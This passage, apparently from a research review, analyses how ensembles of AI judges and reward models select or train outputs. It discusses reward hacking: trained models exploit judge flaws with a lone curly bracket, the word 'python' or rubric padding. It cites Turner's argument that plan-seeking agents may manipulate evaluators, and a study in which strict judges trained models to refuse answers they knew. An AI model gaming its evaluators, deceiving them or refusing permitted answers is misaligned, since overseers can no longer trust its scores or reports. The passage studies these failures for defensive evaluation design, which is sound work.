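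A system can also require several objections before it rejects a candidate. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked outputs from six generators. The largest error for any generator was 14.8% with a majority vote and 2.8% when four objections were enough to reject an output. These judges were too lenient, which is when a minority veto should help most. Suppose 14 independent judges each detect 40% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 5% of good ones. A rule that needs eight approvals blocks 31% of the bad outputs, while a veto by any four judges blocks 88% and rejects only 0.4% of the good ones. A veto by any single judge would reject 51% of the good ones.

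With stricter judges, the same rule could do harm. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied a seven-judge panel that checked code and in which strict judges outnumbered lenient ones. The panel wrongly rejected 7.5% of correct programs when the vote was clear and 33.7% when it was close. Requiring a clear majority would also have rejected the correct programs that passed on a close vote.

### Unusual candidates

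Caution changes the ranking when evaluators disagree more about some candidates than others. Reward models have seen few examples of an unusual answer, so their errors on it are probably larger. If the standard deviation is 2 for an unusual answer and 1 for an ordinary one, the minimum of five scores understates the unusual answer by 2.33 points on average and the ordinary one by 1.16. The unusual answer must therefore be 1.16 points better to get the same average score, or 1.54 points better with ten evaluators. Uncertainty-weighted scoring with λ = 0.5, which subtracts half the variance from the mean, requires an advantage of 1.2 points with five evaluators and never more than 1.5 with a larger ensemble.

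Part of this handicap is justified, because a high score for an unusual answer is more likely to be a mistake. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of answer. With five evaluators, an answer's expected quality is then 0.83 times its mean score if it is ordinary and 0.56 times its mean score if it is unusual. An unusual answer with a mean score of 3 therefore has the same expected quality as an ordinary one with a mean score of 2.

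But unusual answers may vary more in quality, since they include both brilliant ideas and blunders. If their quality has a standard deviation of 2, their factor is 4/(4 + 0.8), which is also 0.83. The same mean score then implies the same expected quality for both kinds of answer, so any penalty for disagreement only does harm. This is more likely for a system that looks for original plans than for one that answers routine questions.

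### Candidates on which people differ

Some disagreement reflects differences in what people want. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. After training on everyone's preferences, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, which slightly pleases the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

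Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference training ranks responses by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This ranking therefore gives too little weight to a few people with strong preferences. Several reward models trained on the same pooled preferences would all learn this ranking, so they would not disagree about it.

Distributional preference learning instead gives each response a range of scores. In one version the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and training fits them to people's choices with

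P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cautious system can then rank responses by a low quantile, such as the score that 99% of the distribution exceeds, which is μ − 2.33σ. A response with μ = 2 and σ = 1.5 gets −1.5 and loses to one with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, which gets −0.2.

The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The models had no information about which criterion each rater had used. The researchers measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and how often it picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts.

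| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The table shows the better of two distributional versions. In the other, using the quantile reduced harmful choices from 30.5% to 20.3% and helpfulness accuracy from 68.4% to 66.4%. Compared with the ordinary model, caution lowered helpfulness accuracy by only about two percentage points in both versions. But the harmless test prompts probably contain few responses that divide people, so the test provides little evidence about the loss on contested questions.

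Scoring by a low quantile does not always protect a minority. Suppose 20% of students have low incomes, and including information about the Pell Grant raises an answer's score by 5 points for each of them and lowers it by 0.1 points for every other student. On average, the information adds 0.92 points. If an answer without the information scores zero for everyone, an answer with it has a 1% quantile of −0.1, and the cautious rule leaves the information out. If low-income students instead score the answer with the information as zero, the answer without it scores −5 for them, and the rule includes the information. Both descriptions fit the same preferences, because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Someone has to decide what counts as harm, and one way to ask people directly is to let them reject every response, as in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*.

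Giving an answer a low score because a minority objects seems right when the answer would seriously harm that minority and an acceptable alternative exists, as with most jailbreak prompts, but not when a few people only dislike its tone or opinion. Almost every interesting answer annoys somebody, so a rule that defers to the most annoyed 1% will favour bland answers.

### Checking disputed candidates instead of rejecting them

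When evaluators disagree about a candidate, a system can gather more evidence instead of lowering the candidate's score, which gives a good candidate a chance to recover.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built such a system for judges that compare two responses. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is too low, a stronger model takes over, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. To measure confidence, they prompt the judge up to five times, each time with examples of human choices, and average its probabilities. In the main version, each prompt has the judge imitate a different human annotator, so confidence is low when the imitated annotators disagree.

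The confidence threshold is based on about 500 human-labeled comparisons. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, as long as an upper confidence limit on the error rate stays within the developer's tolerance. If 100 comparisons pass the threshold and the judge disagrees with the human labels on 5 of them, the 90% upper limit is about 9%, just within a tolerance of 10%.

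On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a single prompt per judge and a target of 80%, the system gave a verdict on 77.6% of comparisons for about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. With a target of 85%, it gave a verdict on 60.9% for about two thirds of the cost. People also disagreed more about the comparisons it left undecided. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority's answer on those, against 90.2% on the rest, so sending them to one person would often capture only one side of a real disagreement.

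The guarantee covers agreement with people on comparisons like those in the calibration data. Jung and colleagues found that it still held for responses from new models, but they did not test responses selected by a search for high scores. Escalation also cannot catch mistakes that the judges make with confidence, and a wide search favours those mistakes.

Zhou and Lin designed JuryProbe for such cases. They first test the panel on labelled claims and classify it as high-risk if the judges approve the same false claims much more often than independent errors would explain. When a high-risk panel approves a claim by majority, the same three judges check it again with a trusted reference text. The table shows the results for claims with altered numbers, out of 300 claims per run.

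| Policy | False claims approved | True claims approved | Claims checked against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Unanimous vote | 20.1% | 27.3% | 0 |
| Check disputed claims | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 |
| JuryProbe: check majority approvals | 0% | 58.1% | 151 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 300 |

Checking disputed claims recovers good candidates that a vote would reject, and checking approvals removes errors that the judges share. By these figures, a system that checked everything except unanimous rejections would approve 76% of true claims and no false ones, with about 211 checks.

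The zeros are a best case, because each false claim differed from its reference by a single fact. On scientific claims, with the full abstract of the relevant paper as the reference, JuryProbe cut approvals of false claims from 21% to 1.6% and approvals of true claims from 59% to 51%. When the reference came from a simple keyword search, false approvals stayed near 2%, but the panel approved only about 30% of the true claims. Larger judges still needed checks. Without references, a panel with models of 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously approved 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small panel.

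A reference can also lead judges to approve false claims. When the researchers made claims false by adding a self-contradictory statement, the judges approved 1.3% of these claims from memory and 13.8% with the reference, which did not mention the added statement.

### What the checks cost

In Zhou and Lin's tests, the model calls cost about a thousandth of a cent per claim, so nearly all the expense is in obtaining trustworthy references. JuryProbe needed about 2.4 checks to block one false claim with an altered number and 6.4 to block one with a replaced name. Checking approved claims is therefore worthwhile if a check costs less than about 42% of the harm from a false approval for altered numbers, or about 16% for replaced names. If references are very cheap, checking every claim is even better.

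These figures assume that half of all claims are false. If only one in 100 were false and the approval rates stayed the same, it would take about 136 checks to block one altered number. The developer also needs several hundred labelled claims to test the panel, and has to repeat the test when the kind of claim changes. A panel that had passed the test on one kind of claim approved up to 43% of the false claims of another kind.

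Best-of-n needs far fewer checks, because only the candidate the system is about to choose matters. In the earlier example of a rare trick that fools every evaluator, a search through 1,000 candidates finds one with the trick on average, and any such candidate ranks first. If a check reliably exposes the trick, the system needs two checks per search on average, and the winner's quality rises from −0.42 to about 2.29. The system has to rank candidates by mean score for this to work, because a cautious rule may push a good but disputed candidate so far down that nobody checks it.

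### When caution is worth its cost

When checks are unavailable or too expensive, the choice is between the mean and a cautious rule, and it depends heavily on how many candidates the system searches. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, study a system that picks at random among the candidates an evaluator approves. Let p be the share of good candidates and α the share of bad ones that the evaluator approves. If it never rejects a good candidate, the probability that the chosen one is good approaches

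p / (p + (1−p)α)

as the number of candidates grows, and no amount of further search gets past this ceiling. If the evaluator instead rejects some good candidates but approves no bad ones, the probability approaches 1.

The conclusion that false rejections only slow the search down holds only when α is zero. If the evaluator also rejects a share β of the good candidates, the ceiling becomes p(1−β) / (p(1−β) + α(1−p)). With p = 10% and α = 5%, rejecting 23% of good candidates lowers the ceiling from 69% to 63%. Caution therefore raises the ceiling only if it reduces false approvals by a larger factor than true ones, which unanimity failed to do for altered numbers.

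When no bad candidate gets through, false rejections matter mainly in small searches. If one candidate in ten is good and each evaluator independently vetoes 5% of good candidates, the chance of approving at least one good candidate out of four is 33% with one evaluator and 28% with five. With 64 candidates, both chances exceed 99%.

The same pattern appears when evaluators give scores. Suppose five evaluators have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, as before, and one candidate in 1,000 has a quality of −2 but contains a trick that makes three evaluators score it 10. The other two score it about −2. The next table gives the approximate average quality of the winner.

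| Candidates | Mean, no tricks | Mean, with the trick | Minimum, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |

Using the minimum loses between 0.1 and 0.2 points in every row, while the loss from the trick grows from almost nothing to more than 3 points. The two losses are equal at around 30 candidates. This fits the earlier experiments. The minimum did slightly worse than the mean when Eisenstein and colleagues searched through 64 candidates, but it avoided the mean's overoptimization when Coste and colleagues searched through 12,500.

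The break-even point also depends on how bad a mistake can be. Suppose the trick did far more harm than any evaluator noticed, so that its quality was −20 but its five scores were unchanged. The minimum would then beat the mean with only five candidates. A user can discard a poor draft, so a system that writes drafts has little reason to reject disputed ones. A deleted database or a half-built factory is much harder to undo, while wrongly rejecting a plan usually just means taking time to find another. Caution is therefore much more valuable in those cases, even in a small search.

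## What happens as the search for high scores intensifies

The fourth premise in the case for several evaluators is that the search does not find candidates that all of them score too highly. Whether this holds depends on how hard the system searches and on whether the search changes the model that writes the candidates.

### Picking candidates and training the generator

Best-of-n selects from n candidates without changing the generator, so it makes any given output at most n times as likely. If the generator uses a trick once in a million answers, a search through 1,000 candidates returns the trick at most once in 1,000 searches. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because rewarding a trick makes the generator more likely to use it again. If every training step raised the odds of the trick by 10%, about 145 steps would raise them from one in a million to even.

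A panel that accurately scores the untrained generator's answers may do badly later, once training has changed those answers. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, cites a model that checked answers without a reference answer. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generators it checked became stronger. That comparison is across different generators, and the review found few direct measurements of how evaluators' errors change during a training run.

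Ordinary tests can mislead even about best-of-n. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2026 study by Landesberg on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated the value of its picks when it chose the best of four answers, because most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

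Suppose average answer quality varies between prompts with a variance of 9, and the answers to a single prompt vary with a variance of 1. A judge's score for an answer is the average quality of answers to that prompt plus random noise with a variance of 1. Across all answers, its scores have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality, yet its pick among four answers to one prompt is no better than a random pick. Averaging 100 such judges would raise the correlation to about 0.95, but the picks would still be random. A developer should therefore measure a panel's accuracy within each prompt.

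### Which mistakes training finds

Training can reinforce a mistake only if the generator makes it and the evaluator rewards it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied the rates at which these two things happen to predict which flaw in a judge a model would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a single judge as the only source of reward. Some of their judges accepted absurd answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before this training, the model wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned it on data containing 14 of these patterns at chosen rates.

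The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest product of the two rates. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of them. The time before exploitation started was roughly inversely proportional to the product. The product predicts only the first exploit, because in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often became common later.

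Lyu and colleagues' results suggest how a panel could help, although they did not test one. One of their judges accepted the curly bracket on 63% of problems, and the model that judge was built from accepted it on 13%. A panel that required both to approve would accept it on at most 13%, which should delay the exploit almost fivefold, perhaps past the end of training. The delay would be much shorter for a pattern that both judges usually accept.

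Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only answer that earns a reward. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and rescales their rewards, so a rewarded answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one in its group, but about 0.5 if six answers are rewarded.

Random mistakes do much less damage than mistakes a model can learn to trigger. Suppose a checker wrongly approves a share a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones, at random. The average reward for an answer is then

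a + (1 − a − b) × r

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training compares answers with one another, so the constant a drops out and the useful signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b. With a = 20% and b = 10%, it keeps 70% of its strength. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although another model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

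In another study covered by the review, Egashira and colleagues gave a checker a flaw that a model could exploit. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Averaging several evaluators removes mostly random errors, which training often tolerates anyway. It can also reduce the reward for a trick if some evaluators detect it. In the Egashira study, the model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

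A model in training does not always exploit an error that every member of an ensemble shares. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge's score, such as a bonus for self-praise or particular words. For the model, this is like a bias shared by a whole ensemble. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the other two settings it had not exploited the bias by the end of training, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature.

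A mistake also spreads more easily if the evaluator makes it on many prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on a prompt whose checker accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely everywhere, and training on one whose checker rejects it makes it less likely. Without this sharing, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should in theory keep accepted wrong answers as common relative to right ones as before, because it treats equally rewarded answers to a prompt alike.

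Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. After training, that share was 2.5% when only one prompt accepted each wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 prompts accepted the same one. The increase to 16.0% was within the noise, but with a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points. Although the model is tiny, the result suggests that a general bias, such as favoring confident answers, is more dangerous than the same number of unrelated factual mistakes.

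### One judge for training, three for checking

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI used a panel of models to examine what another model learned from a single judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, and the training judge decided which of its criteria an answer met. The panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same answers by the same rubrics but had no influence on the training.

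Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then measured the share of these that all three panel judges rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance in the rubric.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
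| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each configuration had only one training run, but models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weak medical judge.

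The table probably understates the problem because it counts only mistakes that all three panel judges caught. It omits any mistake that the panel shares with the training judge.

GPT-5.4 also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the training judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it had credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it had accepted a related topic or idea in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Judges of different strength may therefore have the same weaknesses. This evidence is limited, since OpenAI built both training judges and the model that sorted their mistakes.

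Even the strong judge could not make up for a poor rubric. After the model was trained on medical tasks with that judge, the three panel judges preferred its answer to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more wrong ones.

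Three frontier judges from different companies reached opposite verdicts depending on their instructions. Judges that use the same rubric share its gaps, so adding one judge that works without the rubric may improve a panel more than adding several that use it.

### Training against several judges

That study used its panel only to observe, not to train models. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and note that the methods for combining judges in their review had not been tried in reinforcement learning. Two experiments outside their review trained models directly against several language-model evaluators, and in both, the trained models learned errors that the evaluators shared.

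In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, using four evaluators, one of them the model in training, did not prevent a collapse in mathematical accuracy. The reward averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities that an answer was correct, so one low probability reduced it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If three evaluators give an answer a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of about 31%.

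In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. When judges accepted too many wrong answers, the models learned to answer every question, so the researchers made the judges stricter until each accepted only 35% of the answers the model gave before this training.

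The strict judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the models refused to name most such capitals, even on new questions, though they could name them before. The table shows the share of previously known capitals of former states that each model refused to name.

| Source of reward | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
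| Qwen judge | 82% | 98% |
| Mistral judge | 64% | 94% |
| Gemma judge | 56% | 91% |
| OLMo judge | 53% | 89% |
| Majority of five judges | 85% | 95% |

The majority vote harmed the Qwen model more than any of the four single judges in the table did. The judges came from different developers but often rejected the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

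Only 12 of the 750 training questions concerned a former state whose capital the model named correctly, and the majority rejected 10 or 11 of those answers. To test whether so few verdicts could matter, Yue and Vance copied one judge's verdicts and changed only the ones on those 12 answers. The Llama model then refused to name 31% of the known capitals when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all were rejected. The model had not forgotten the capitals, since it named 95% of those it had refused correctly when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know".

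These are wrong rejections, whereas the fourth premise concerns wrong approvals. In the same study, wrong approvals of single answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. The judges' shared doubt about a recognisable type of question did spread, and requiring unanimous approval would make this problem worse.

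Both experiments used fairly small open models as judges. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model against a panel of frontier judges, so it is unknown how long such a panel would prevent overoptimization.

### When errors can be extreme

The earlier bound on overstatement, which grows with the square root of log K, assumes that huge errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution. It proves that with such errors, some trained models can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any better than the original model, and that a KL penalty does not prevent this.

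Suppose evaluator errors larger than t have a probability of 1/t³, so that an error above a million occurs once in 10¹⁸ outputs. Training that makes such outputs appear once in 1,000 would raise the average score by at least 1,000. Because 99.9% of the outputs would hardly change, the KL divergence would be only about 0.03 and average quality would barely change. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average score by 1,000 through errors alone would require a KL divergence of 500,000.

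Heavy-tailed errors also make best-of-n less reliable. In the earlier example with normal errors, a candidate with a score of 10 has an expected quality of 5. If the distribution of quality stays the same but errors have the heavy tail above, expected quality is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and about 0.04 at a score of 100. A moderately high score is still good evidence of quality, but an extremely high score is almost entirely due to error.

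Using several evaluators helps a great deal if they make their extreme errors independently. With the same tail, one evaluator overrates a candidate by more than 10 points once in 1,000 cases. The mean of five independent evaluators does so roughly once in 25,000, because a single huge error is enough to raise the mean that far. The minimum does so once in 10¹⁵, because all five would have to overrate the same candidate by that much. If the evaluators share the extreme error, it occurs once in 1,000 cases whichever rule the system uses.

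Kwa and colleagues tested reward models whose errors seemed to be light-tailed, but they warn that the errors of future reward sources may not be. Light-tailed errors do not make training safe. A judge that answers only yes or no can never be wrong by more than one point, but the models Lyu and colleagues trained still learned to fool such judges.

### Searching for plans that evaluators rate highly

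In *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues against building agents that aim to find highly rated plans.

1. An agent searches for the plan that its evaluator, perhaps a model of a thoughtful human, will rate highest.
2. Some possible plans would get high ratings because they mislead or manipulate the evaluator.
3. Such a plan can be rated above every honest plan, so an agent that wants the highest rating has a reason to look for it.
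4. The evaluator therefore has to judge correctly every plan that the agent could find, and nobody knows how to build such an evaluator.

Turner prefers an agent that cares about the outcome itself. An agent that wants diamonds, for example, has no reason to look for a plan that merely makes it expect many diamonds. He does not object to an agent considering a few plans and choosing the one that seems best, which is close to a small best-of-n search.

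One reply is that most practical systems search only modestly. They sample plans from a model that mostly writes ordinary ones, so the cleverest deceptions never reach the evaluator. But the distinction between modest and intensive search weakens if developers then train the model on the highest-scoring plans.

Another reply is that the evaluator can improve along with the agent, and only needs to be right about plans the agent can find. The Scale AI study partly supports this. With the strong judge, the share of unjustified credits did not grow during training, although it never dropped below 15%.

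Another objection is that an agent with the right values must still predict which plans will work, so choosing the plan with the best prediction runs into Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse. Turner answers that such an agent would want to avoid being fooled, and could search less or check more. That would help against deliberate deception, but training can produce exploitation without any intention to deceive. The models that learned to write a curly bracket did so because training made rewarded outputs more frequent, which requires no desire for a high score.

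Adding evaluators that err differently makes misleading plans rarer, but the same argument still applies because the agent is in effect facing a single evaluator, made up of the panel and its voting rule. Rarity protects better against random sampling than against an agent that understands the evaluators, since such an agent can construct a plan that scores well with all five.

Drexler's proposal to carry out plans in small steps offers a different kind of protection, because the results of the first steps may contradict the plan's claims, regardless of how the evaluators rated the plan. This works only if the early steps are reversible and the problem shows up in time.
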